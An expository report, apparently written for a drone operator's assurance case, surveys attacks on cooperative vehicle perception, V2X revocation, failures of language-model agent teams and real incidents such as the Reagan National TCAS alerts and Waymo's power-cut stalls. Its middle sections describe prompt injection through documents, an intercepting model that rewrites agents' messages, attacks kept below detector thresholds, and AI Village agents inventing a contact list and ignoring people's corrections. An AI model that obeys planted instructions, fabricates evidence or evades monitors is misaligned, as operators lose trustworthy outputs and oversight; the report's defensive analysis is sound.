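According to the paper's abstract, CAD caught 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%. The results for individual attacks are lower, at 81% to 84%, and are the better figures for a developer to use. On the Mcity recordings, CAD caught 85.3% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.6%, and its alarms came about 1.5 seconds before the collision or emergency stop. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 21 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, so it has about half a second to react.

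CAD cannot help in areas that no honest car can see. In the simulated scenes, honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres, but each scene contained several connected cars, and coverage would be lower with only two. CAD is also less accurate with small objects. When the targets were pedestrians, the false positive rate rose by about 12 percentage points, because a conflict the size of a person looks much like an ordinary mapping error.

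### Small shifts in the position of a real car

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit CAD's tolerance for small errors. Qingzhao Zhang and Z. Morley Mao worked on both studies. This time the attacker made a real car near the victim appear up to half a metre from its true position across successive frames, rather than inventing or hiding a car.

The attack was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, in a closed loop, meaning that the victim's responses affected what it saw next. In the move-in tests, the attack made a car in the next lane appear to drift into the victim's lane. The victim braked without cause in 9 of 12 runs and lost an average of 11.7 kilometres an hour, about half its speed, within a second. In the move-out tests, the attack made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs,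 and in the worst one it was a tenth of a second from a collision while still travelling at 22 kilometres an hour.

With only 12 runs, the true rate of unwarranted braking could be from about 43% to 95%. The simulated team had only the victim and the attacker, so no honest third car could contradict the false position. In separate single-frame tests, one to three honest cars weakened the attack only slightly, so the protection that Tu and colleagues found from having more honest cars does not fully apply to this attack.

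The researchers also applied the attack to recorded traffic, where the victim could not react, and counted how often its software predicted that another car would come within three metres. At that distance, driving software would brake hard. The attack produced such predictions in 19% to 50% of simulated scenes, depending on the perception model and on what the attacker knew, but in only 7% to 11% of scenes recorded with real vehicles. One likely reason is that the real cars were further apart to begin with. Without an attack, the predicted closest distance averaged about seven metres in the real scenes and under five in the simulated ones.

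The table shows the share of these attacks that each of four detectors caught when set to flag 5% of harmless cases. LUCIA and MADE are earlier defences that compare cars' feature maps, and PoseGuard is the researchers' own.

| Detector | Simulated scenes | Scenes recorded with real vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 5.0–13.1% | 5.5–6.5% |
| LUCIA | 4.8–8.5% | 4.4% |
| MADE | 6.8–7.5% | 5.5% |
| PoseGuard | 57.6–83.8% | 48.9–53.3% |

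A detector that flagged 5% of cases at random would catch 5% of attacks. The three earlier detectors were therefore close to useless against this attack, although CAD had caught more than 80% of ghost and hidden cars.

### Why a detector tuned to large errors misses small ones

In the 2026 tests, CAD ignored conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. A ghost car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide on an empty road creates a conflict of 7.2 square metres, well above that threshold. If a real car of that size is reported half a metre to one side of its true position, the false box still covers most of the car, and the conflict is a strip of at most 2 square metres, which CAD ignores.

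Lowering the threshold would cause false alarms, because maps from honest cars also disagree. If one car's scan is a tenth of a second older than another's, a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour appears 1.4 metres further back, creating a conflict of about 2.5 square metres unless the software corrects for the delay. The correction is imperfect. In the 2023 study, the researchers delayed lidar frames at random. With correction, CAD caught 60% of ghosts and 40% of hidden objects at a false positive rate below 5%. Without correction, it caught 35% of ghosts and 15% of hidden objects. These figures include natural detection errors as well as attacks.

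Noise therefore limits how small an error a detector can catch, and an attacker can keep the errors in its false reports below that limit. The drone developer should measure how much honest drones disagree at the real site, then show that a false report within that range cannot bring a drone too close to a structure.

LUCIA misses small shifts for another reason, which is that it averages over the whole feature map. Suppose a map has $N$ cells, an attack affects $n$ of them, and the difference between two cars' maps in those cells is $r$ times its usual size. The average difference over the whole map then grows by a factor of

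$$1 + \frac{n}{N}(r-1).$$

The maps in the 2026 study had about 140,000 cells, and the area around one car took up about 400 of them. Even if the difference in those cells is nine times the usual size, the average across the map rises by only 2.3%. In the tests, the attack lowered LUCIA's average trust score for the attacker from 0.509 to 0.494.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) describes the same dilution in defences that keep one trust score per vehicle. Suppose a car reports 20 objects in every frame, and one of them is always false. If its score is the share of its reports that other cars confirm, it scores 95% while lying about the one object that matters. The paper's method, SABER, gives each suspicious combination of vehicle and object its own trust score, so true reports about other objects no longer offset the lie. The method would still need a check precise enough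 to detect the false position. If two boxes count as a match whenever they largely overlap, other cars would still confirm a report that places a car half a metre from its true position.

Other defences differ in which cars they assume to be honest. ROBOSAC looks for a subset of teammates without attackers by repeatedly combining data from random subsets and comparing the result with what the car sees by itself. It caught at most 5% of shifted cars in the single-frame tests. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) does not assume that any vehicle is honest, and estimates the number of malicious vehicles and the probability that each vehicle is benign. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) concludes that driving systems should treat consistency checks between vehicles as a core requirement.

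### Why a single frame does not show the harm

A single-frame test measures how far a detected box moves, but a car's decision to brake depends on boxes from successive frames. Tracking software links these boxes into a path, prediction software extends the path into the future, and planning software then decides whether to brake.

A small error grows along the way because the tracker also estimates speed. Suppose a neighbouring car appears to move half a metre sideways over three frames, or 0.3 seconds. This looks like a sideways speed of 1.7 metres a second. If the prediction software extends that movement for two more seconds, it places the car

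$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{0.3} \times 2 \approx 3.8 \text{ metres}$$

to the side of its true path, which is about the width of a lane. Real software is more complicated than this, but the tests gave similar results. The attack caused a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, and the prediction software turned this into three to five metres.

Testing single frames would have shown a half-metre error in each, which testers might have judged harmless. The drone developer should therefore test falsified messages with the whole system running, for as long as an attack might last.

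### Checking one object at a time

PoseGuard avoids the dilution by checking objects separately. It first selects those whose predicted paths come close to the car's own planned path. It then compares the car's detections from all the cars' data with those from its own sensors alone. If the two disagree about an object, PoseGuard compares the cars' feature maps around that object and raises an alarm if they differ more than they do in 95% of harmless cases.

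PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs, but the rates in the table show its limits better. It missed about half of the attacks in scenes recorded with real vehicles. Its 5% false positive rate is also high for a check that can run ten times a second, because an honest car that keeps reaching the last stage would set off a false alarm every two seconds on average.

An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could avoid detection more often by using a gentler version of the attack. In single-frame tests on simulated data, this version moved the target as intended in 42% to 68% of cases, compared with 75% to 94% for the full version, but PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of the gentler attacks. The tests of whole driving scenes used the full version, so the 58% to 84% detection rate does not cover the gentler one. Zhang and colleagues say that PoseGuard is not guaranteed to solve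 the problem. It also does not specify how a car should respond to an alarm.

### Real vehicles, recordings and simulation

Each of these studies used a different mix of real and simulated parts.

| Experiment | Where the sensor data came from | Did the victim's driving respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 2021 | Real lidar recordings, re-simulated from other cars' positions | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023, simulated scenes | Driving simulator | No |
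| Zhang and colleagues, 2023, Mcity | Three real cars, with the attacks added to the recordings | Driving software responded during replay |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026, recorded traffic | Simulated dataset and recordings from real vehicles | No, only its predictions changed |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026, closed loop | Driving simulator | Yes, at every frame |

No moving car in these experiments received falsified data over the radio and acted on it. The Mcity recordings show that the attacks work on data with real sensor noise and timing differences. They do not show how a car would behave after its first wrong reaction, because a recording continues the same way whatever the car does. The closed-loop tests show how the car reacts, but they use simulated lidar.

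In single-frame tests with shifts of half a metre to two metres, CAD detected 47% to 73% of attacks in simulated data but 21.5% in recordings from real vehicles. Occupancy maps that honest vehicles built from real scans differed so much that the attacks no longer stood out. Detection rates measured in simulation are therefore likely to be higher than those on the road.

All the perception models came from academic research. Commercial systems may have unpublished defences, and they may also have weaknesses that no outsider has tested. The drone developer can go further than these studies by flying a few drones over an empty field, sending one of them false reports, and placing virtual structures in its map so that a wrong turn does no damage.

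### Certificates, misbehaviour reports and revocation

If a detector identifies a car that sends false messages, other cars should stop relying on it. On public roads, this depends on vehicle certificates, which are digital identity documents unrelated to the mathematical certificates for policies. A signature proves only who sent a message, so the system needs a way to withdraw the certificate of a sender whose messages are false.

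*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American design for a system that enrols vehicles, issues and revokes certificates, and collects misbehaviour reports. V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, means communication between vehicles and whatever is around them. Each car has a long-term credential, which it shows only to the authorities, and a supply of temporary certificates called pseudonyms, which it uses to sign messages to other cars. It changes pseudonyms regularly so that nobody can track it by its radio messages.

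*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes the steps that lead to revocation. A car detects implausible data, such as an impossible position or speed, and reports the sender's pseudonym to a revocation authority. When the reports pass a threshold, the authority orders revocation. An industry report, 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), assigns these tasks to separate bodies, including a misbehaviour authority and a signer of revocation lists.

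A false sender therefore remains trusted for

$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{revoke}}.$$

The last term depends on how the system revokes certificates. In the American design, the authority sends every car a list of revoked certificates. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, point out that these lists grow over time and take longer to distribute and check. A single entry can cover all of one car's pseudonyms, but each receiver then needs longer to decide whether to accept a message. Cars also lose their connection or are switched off, so *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) studies ways to send each car only the entries that matter for its current trip.

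The European standard relies on expiry instead. The authority refuses to issue new pseudonyms to the offending car, which can keep using the ones it has. If a car stores a week's supply, it can stay trusted for up to seven days, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022). If it stores a three-year supply, expiry is no use for revocation. The move-in attack needed about a second to halve the victim's speed, and in seven days a car that drives for an hour a day and sends ten messages a second could send another 252,000 messages with valid signatures.

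Shorter supplies would narrow this window, but cars would have to contact the authority more often. Scopelliti and colleagues propose self-revocation, in which a protected chip in each car holds the car's keys and deletes them when the authority orders it to. An attacker who controls the rest of the car may block the order. In an earlier proposal, the chip also deletes the keys if regular keep-alive messages stop arriving, but an attacker could let those messages through and block only the order. Scopelliti and colleagues' design guarantees a maximum time to revocation even if an attacker drops or delays orders. They verified the design with a program that checks security proofs and tested it in a virtual network, not on vehicles. The design assumes that the attacker cannot break into the chip.

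Faster revocation would not help against a sender that nobody detects. With a false positive rate of 5%, honest cars also get reported, so the authority has to set its threshold high enough to avoid revoking them. A malicious car whose small shifts trigger alarms in 5% to 13% of cases may not stand out from honest cars. If the authority lowers the threshold, a few malicious cars could get an honest one revoked through false reports.

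The drone operator has an easier task because one organisation owns all ten keys and the drones don't need pseudonyms. The ground station can broadcast a signed order to ignore drone 3, and any drone that receives it can comply at the next step. To stop an attacker from blocking only that order, the ground station can include the current list of trusted drones in every keep-alive message. A drone that receives no recent list can then detect that its own list may be out of date.

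## Tests and risk analyses of language-model agents that message each other

The ten drones exchange positions and obstacle reports in a fixed format. Suppose their operator also runs four software agents in the site office. A planner turns the maintenance list into flight tasks, an analyst describes the damage in the photographs, a scheduler books repairs, and a reviewer checks the work orders. Each agent uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Other software carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results to it. The four agents message each other in ordinary English.

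### Messages in ordinary language

A drone's software stores the number from an obstacle report in a fixed field and treats it only as a distance. A language model, however, receives its instructions, evidence and teammates' messages all as text, and has no reliable way to separate commands from content. In an attack known as prompt injection, a contractor's report might contain a sentence addressed to whichever agent reads it, and an analyst agent may obey that sentence instead of summarising it.

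People can read these messages, unlike the learned messages of some robots, but they can't tell from the text alone whether "no corrosion on tank 4" is true. There is also no numerical range outside which a message counts as abnormal. The drones' threat model could limit the size of a change to a message, but adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning.

Agents also introduce noise when they misread instructions, pass on errors or lose context. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an employee who asks an assistant for a trip to Sydney without mentioning a departure airport or fare class. The assistant passes on the request accurately, but the booking agent relies on its usual assumptions for the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. They also cite a study by Cemri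 and colleagues in which roughly a third of failures in teams of language models were due to coordination between agents.

The main proposed remedy is a structured handoff, a message with named fields, such as departure airport and cabin class for a flight booking. Ordinary code can then detect an empty field and stop the booking. This restores some of the checking that fixed-format robot messages allow, but a field can still contain a plausible wrong value.

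### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a message makes an agent abandon an answer it would have got right. The first of two agents drafted an answer. The second received the draft together with its own evidence, such as the relevant paragraphs, and gave the final answer. Four of the five task sets were questions about written passages, and the fifth was database queries. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote most of the drafts, and five models from different developers took the second role.

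The second agent could solve 2,667 items without the draft. When shown the draft, it got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong, and this rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. Gong and colleagues checked 82 such cases individually, and in 77 of them the second agent had copied the draft's wrong answer.

Drafts also corrected answers that would otherwise have been wrong. When the second agent had its own evidence, the two effects almost cancelled out, and the draft changed overall accuracy by −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3). A developer who checked only average accuracy would miss the problem.

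The content of the message caused the errors. When the researchers reversed the conclusion of a correct draft but kept its citations and format, accuracy fell in all 11 combinations they tested. Letting the second agent answer before it saw the draft did not protect it from wrong drafts. More accurate models produced fewer wrong drafts as the first agent, but the wrong drafts they did produce still overrode correct answers.

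The defences worked only in part. General warnings helped a little, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In most of the reasoning that the researchers examined closely, the second agent cited the right evidence and then gave the wrong answer from the draft anyway. Removing the draft raised accuracy by between 1.7 and 10.9 points when the draft was wrong, but lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points when the draft was right. If removal gains $G$ points on wrong drafts and loses $L$ points on right ones, it pays off only when the share of removed drafts that really are wrong exceeds

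$$\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

This threshold rises as the first agent gets better, so the detector has to be more accurate. It was about 66% for the database queries, where 61% of drafts were wrong, and 94% for a set of questions where 13% were wrong. On that second set, a detector that caught 80% of the wrong drafts would do more harm than good if it flagged more than about 0.8% of the correct ones.

Each of these tasks had a single, checkable answer, and the second agent's evidence was always sound. An analyst looking at a blurred photograph has weaker evidence, so the override rate in the site office could be quite different.

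### One misinformed agent or a misinformed team

Larger teams often correct a single wrong message. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the input of either one agent or every agent that read the shared task. The tasks were questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The study tested six team structures, which were a chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. All the agents ran on one of three Qwen models from Alibaba.

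Accuracy, averaged over the six structures, fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. Voting or debate can correct an error held by one agent, but not one that every agent has read in the same false document. This is the same problem as a common-cause error among the drones.

The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every structure before the researchers added errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the whole team received them. A structure's accuracy without errors was also a poor guide to its robustness. With a smaller model, the mesh's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%, while the feedback loop's fell only from 34% to 28%.

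Yu and colleagues also tested a way to find the agent that causes a failure. They compare each agent's performance with a reference run and subtract the decline that it inherited from the agents before it:

$$r_v = \max\Bigl(0,\ \Delta h_v - \sum_{u} w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Bigr)$$

Here $\Delta h_v$ is the decline in agent $v$, the sum covers the agents $u$ that send it messages, and $w_{vu}$ is an estimate of how much of $u$'s decline carries over to $v$. The agent with the highest $r_v$ is the main suspect. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, the method located the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only local changes. In a separate repair test, restoring the suspect's original instructions raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged team. The method needs a reference run, which a deployed team does not have for a new task.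 The repair test did not involve falsified messages.

Researchers often use a language model to score the agents' messages, which can also give misleading results. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study in which three agents planned a holiday from partly false information. An agent that reports a teammate's wrong trip length has to mention the wrong number, and the automatic judge counted such reports as new errors. With this kind of scoring, a team can look worse because its agents catch each other's mistakes.

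### Errors along a chain

The site office is a chain in which each agent relies on the one before it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed invented facts through a chain of agents that wrote financial analyses. The probability that an error escaped correction rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last. Early on, an error is a figure that somebody can check against a source, but later agents turn it into confident prose that leaves less to check.

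Checks are therefore most useful near the start. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), most failures that the team could not recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step. GPT-4o introduced errors into 11% of plans on one set of tasks and 40% on another, so a planner's error rate on one kind of work is a poor guide to its error rate on another. The drone operator should compare the planner's flight tasks with the maintenance list before any drone takes off, rather than leave this to the reviewer at the end.

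*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that, of the team structures tested, hierarchical teams lost the least performance when some agents were faulty, at 5.5%. Two added safeguards, the Inspector and the Challenger, recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to faulty agents.

### Instructions hidden in messages

In the experiments so far, the errors came from wrong facts or broken agents. An attacker can also try to give a team new instructions. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) placed an attacking language model between agents to intercept and change their messages. They showed that the attacker could compromise whole teams in several frameworks and communication structures without controlling any of the team's own agents.

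Digital signatures would expose this kind of alteration, as they do for drones. Signatures do not help if an honest agent reads a hidden instruction in a document or web page and repeats it in its own message, because that message has a valid signature. The next agent may then obey the instruction and pass it on. Reid and colleagues call this cascading infection and compare it to computer malware. They cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions, though that figure does not show how many succeeded.

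The Gradient Institute report suggests several controls to weigh up for each use, but does not present them as proven defences. An agent that reads outside text should have no permission to act, so that it cannot carry out a hidden instruction itself. A separate step can rephrase what that agent writes before other agents see it, which may break up the instruction. Software can also label each piece of text with its origin and keep the label through every handoff, so that investigators can find the source later.

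A message can also lead to an unauthorised action when nobody has attacked the team. Suppose the analyst is not allowed to order repairs but tells the scheduler that a valve needs replacing today. The scheduler is allowed to order them and may treat the message as an approved order. Security engineers call an agent like the scheduler a confused deputy. To prevent this, ordinary code should check, when the order is placed, whether a person with the right authority approved it.

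### How far voting carries over from robots

The drones can use resilient consensus to agree on the height of a crane because they can sort numbers and discard the extremes. Language models do not reliably reach even this simple kind of agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked teams of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. With no faulty agent, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The larger of the two Qwen models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. For the larger model, just mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might exist lowered success from 75.4% to 59.1%.

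When the researchers added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, success fell further. The honest agents mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong number. A drone team that cannot agree before a deadline needs a fallback just as much as one that has been misled.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used ordinary code to sort the agents' proposals. Before each of 15 honest agents saw the proposals, the code removed as many of the highest and lowest values as there were malicious agents. In one comparison with two malicious agents, this filtering raised the share of runs that reached agreement from 10% to 100%, though with only ten runs each. Filtering also helped when there were no malicious agents.

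But the attackers did not know about the filter, and they pushed their values towards the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the range of honest values could evade the filter. The experiment also counted agreement on any number as a success, whether or not that number would have been a good choice.

Most office messages can't be sorted this way, since three different repair plans, for example, have no median. Voting still works for a short list of options, such as "repair", "inspect again" or "no action", so the operator could ask several agents to choose from such a list. Voting on free text requires deciding which answers mean the same thing, and if another language model does this, it may also be wrong.

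### Agents that share a model

Voting relies on errors being largely independent. This assumption is hard to defend for software agents, because an operator can start ten agents from one model in seconds, and all ten may misread a sentence in the same way. Errors are not fully independent across different models either. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

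Suppose two agents are each wrong on 20% of questions, and an operator accepts every answer they agree on. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 2.4% of all questions, and 3.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, they agree on everything, so their agreement adds no evidence and 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

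Agents can also become less independent during a discussion, because language models tend to move towards the majority view. Reid and colleagues suggest having agents answer before they see each other's answers, and mixing models from different developers.

Mixing models has limits, as an example from AI Village shows. In this public experiment, agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A model from a different company created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

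### Identity checks and isolation

Much as each drone has a key on a fixed list of ten, each running software agent can have its own identity, tied to a named person responsible for it. A list of agents is harder to maintain than a list of drones, because some agents can start others, which may keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. If several agents share one account, readers of the log cannot tell which of them sent a message.

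Knowing who sent a message is of little use if that information doesn't affect the receiving model's response. Gong and colleagues relabelled the drafts as unverified tool output, or removed the label, and found no significant difference in how often wrong drafts overrode right answers. The operator should therefore have code act on the sender's identity, for example by blocking orders from agents that aren't allowed to place them.

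Code can make a drone rely on its range finder when a message conflicts with it, but telling a language model to put its own evidence first did not reduce overrides of that evidence in Gong and colleagues' tests. An operator could instead have software store the analyst's first answer, compare it with the incoming message and send any disagreement to a person.

Isolation carries over better than voting because it does not depend on the model's judgement. An agent that never receives a customer's address cannot leak it, and one without access to the ordering system cannot place an order. Instructions are a much weaker safeguard. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents that summarised meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit privacy instructions. But isolation also withholds useful information, so too much of it causes the loss of context that structured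 handoffs are meant to prevent.

### Which controls remain when other organisations join

All of these controls require somebody with the authority to apply them to every agent. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, organised its 2026 report for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources around this requirement. The report distinguishes three tiers by the rules that bind all the agents involved. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations work under agreed rules, such as those of an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no shared rules.

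Its predecessor, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), covers only the first tier and describes six ways a team can fail even there. Errors can cascade, messages can be misunderstood, agents with similar models can fail together, and agents can reinforce each other's mistakes. An agent can also make wrong assumptions about what another knows, or pursue its own task in a way that harms the team, as when a scheduler fills every repair slot and leaves none for emergencies. The report warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It recommends testing the whole team in stages, from simulation towards real use, so that early failures do little damage. The 2026 report adds tests of the handoffs between agents, in which agents are missing, replies arrive late, or messages are corrupted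 or contradictory.

The table shows how an operator's control shrinks from tier to tier.

| What the operator wants to do | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect or replace a model | Any agent | Own agents, plus whatever the agreement makes others disclose | Own agents only |
| Test the whole team | Yes | Only together with the others | No, because the other agents are unknown in advance |
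| Identify who is responsible for a sender | Yes | Through a shared identity system | Often impossible |
| Trace a failure | One set of logs | Only if the organisations can join their logs | Own logs only |
| Undo an action | Often, by rolling back | Through a cooling-off period or dispute process | No agreed process |

In the second tier, shared rules can replace some of what the operator loses. Organisations can agree on message formats and on the meaning of words such as "deadline", test their agents together and report incidents to each other. Some gaps remain. In the report's example, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one company, somebody could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods.

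In an open environment, the operator may not know whether a message comes from a person or an agent. Past good behaviour is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an attacker can behave well until the stakes are high. The 2026 report advises treating every outside agent as potentially hostile. An operator can restrict its own agents to a narrow set of actions, or rely on identity systems and standards that others adopt voluntarily.

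The three tiers sort risks and controls, but the report does not measure how well the controls work. Practical experience is also limited. The organisations that Gradient Institute consulted in 2026 rarely connected several agents deliberately, and those that did often had only one agent active at a time.

An operator can move to another tier without noticing. The site office belongs to the first tier as long as its scheduler emails a person at a parts supplier. If the supplier starts using its own agent to reply, the scheduler is exchanging messages with a system the operator has never tested and cannot switch off. The operating conditions in the assurance case should therefore list the outside parties that may send messages to the team, and the operator should repeat the tests when that list changes.

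## Incidents in systems that depend on messages

Public reports of trained agents that did harm because of each other's messages are rare, so this section describes incidents involving aircraft, driverless taxis and trains, which also depend on messages. These incidents show what happens when such systems face real interference, overload and sabotage. Only the taxis had a trained policy, and they exchanged messages with people rather than with each other, so the incidents are poor evidence of how a trained policy reacts to a false message.

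### False collision alerts near Reagan National Airport

On 1 March 2025, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warned pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington about aircraft that did not exist. TCAS works independently of air traffic control and is a last resort when controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. According to a booklet by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), engineers wrote its rules and refined them with millions of computer simulations. TCAS contains no trained policy, and pilots carry out the manoeuvres it recommends.

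A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance and direction, and it reads the altitude if the reply includes one. The unit repeats this every second for up to 30 aircraft within 14 nautical miles, as slides by the FAA describe. It judges danger mainly by time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

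Two aircraft three nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots would meet in 30 seconds. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise keep vertical distance. When both aircraft carry the full version, TCAS II, the units coordinate their advisories over a data link so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

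TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft itself, but has to get the altitude from that aircraft's reply. According to the FAA booklet, the system depends on that altitude being accurate and offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that on 1 March some crews received warnings of a threat from above and instructions to descend, FlightGlobal reported. One crew had an alert at about 1,200 feet and told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). Shepardson (2025) reported in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* that the interference affected at least a dozen flights and that some crews broke off their landings.

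At the hearing on 27 March, Cruz blamed tests of counter-drone equipment by the Secret Service and the Navy. He said the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both agencies against it. When Cruz asked the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, he said this account was accurate. The Secret Service denied it, telling FLYING that it had not tested any drone system in the Washington area on 1 March.

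Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gave more detail in a letter of 14 April, citing an FAA briefing. By analysing radio signals, the FAA had traced the false alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for certain frequencies and with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without notifying the FAA. According to the letter, there were ten resolution advisories and three aborted landings in the first week of March. These counts are not directly comparable with Shepardson's figure of a dozen flights, which covers a single day and may include crews who received only traffic advisories.

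The denial and the FAA's finding could both be literally true. The Secret Service denied *testing* a system on one day, while the letter describes an *activation* during that week. The letter includes questions about which system was activated and whether this was a test or a response to a real drone. It does not explain how the interference came to look like an approaching aircraft, so a developer cannot reproduce the fault from it. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, opened an internal investigation.

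Pilots should not treat such alerts with more suspicion. In a near-collision over Japan in 2001 and the collision at Überlingen in Germany in 2002, pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to their resolution advisories. The safety studies described in the FAA booklet found that TCAS causes some near-collisions, but that there are fewer than a tenth as many with it as there would be without it. Pilots who had learned from false alerts to hesitate would lose part of that benefit. The FAA and the airlines rejected earlier collision-avoidance designs partly because frequent unnecessary alarms near busy airports would have undermined crews' trust.

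### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo runs driverless taxis there, using software that relies on trained neural networks. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, so the cars had not learned to make them through training.

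The main primary source is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first five hours, they had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

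A simple queue shows why a system can cope for hours and then fail quickly. If cars send $\lambda$ requests a minute and $n$ workers need $s$ minutes for each, then once requests exceed capacity the backlog after $t$ minutes is about

$$B(t) = \left(\lambda - \frac{n}{s}\right) t.$$

Waymo's managers told a city hearing that about 70 remote assistants were available at any one time for the whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Waymo has not published how long each check takes, but if it takes one minute, 70 assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars would hardly wait. If requests rose by a third, to 80 a minute, the backlog would grow by ten a minute, and after half an hour a car making a new request would be left standing in the road for more than four minutes.

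Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it is not known what share of the stops happened at dark lights.

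*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), filed on behalf of several city departments, documents the consequences for the emergency services. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The cars' fallback and the hotline for dealing with stuck cars therefore failed together because of the same surge.

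Cars still blocked the streets for a time after the service was suspended, and most of the incidents the SFMTA identified were reported in that period, between 6 and 8 p.m. Some stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, cites this as a weakness of treating every car as independent. An assistant responding to a request from one car may not know that another car has to move first.

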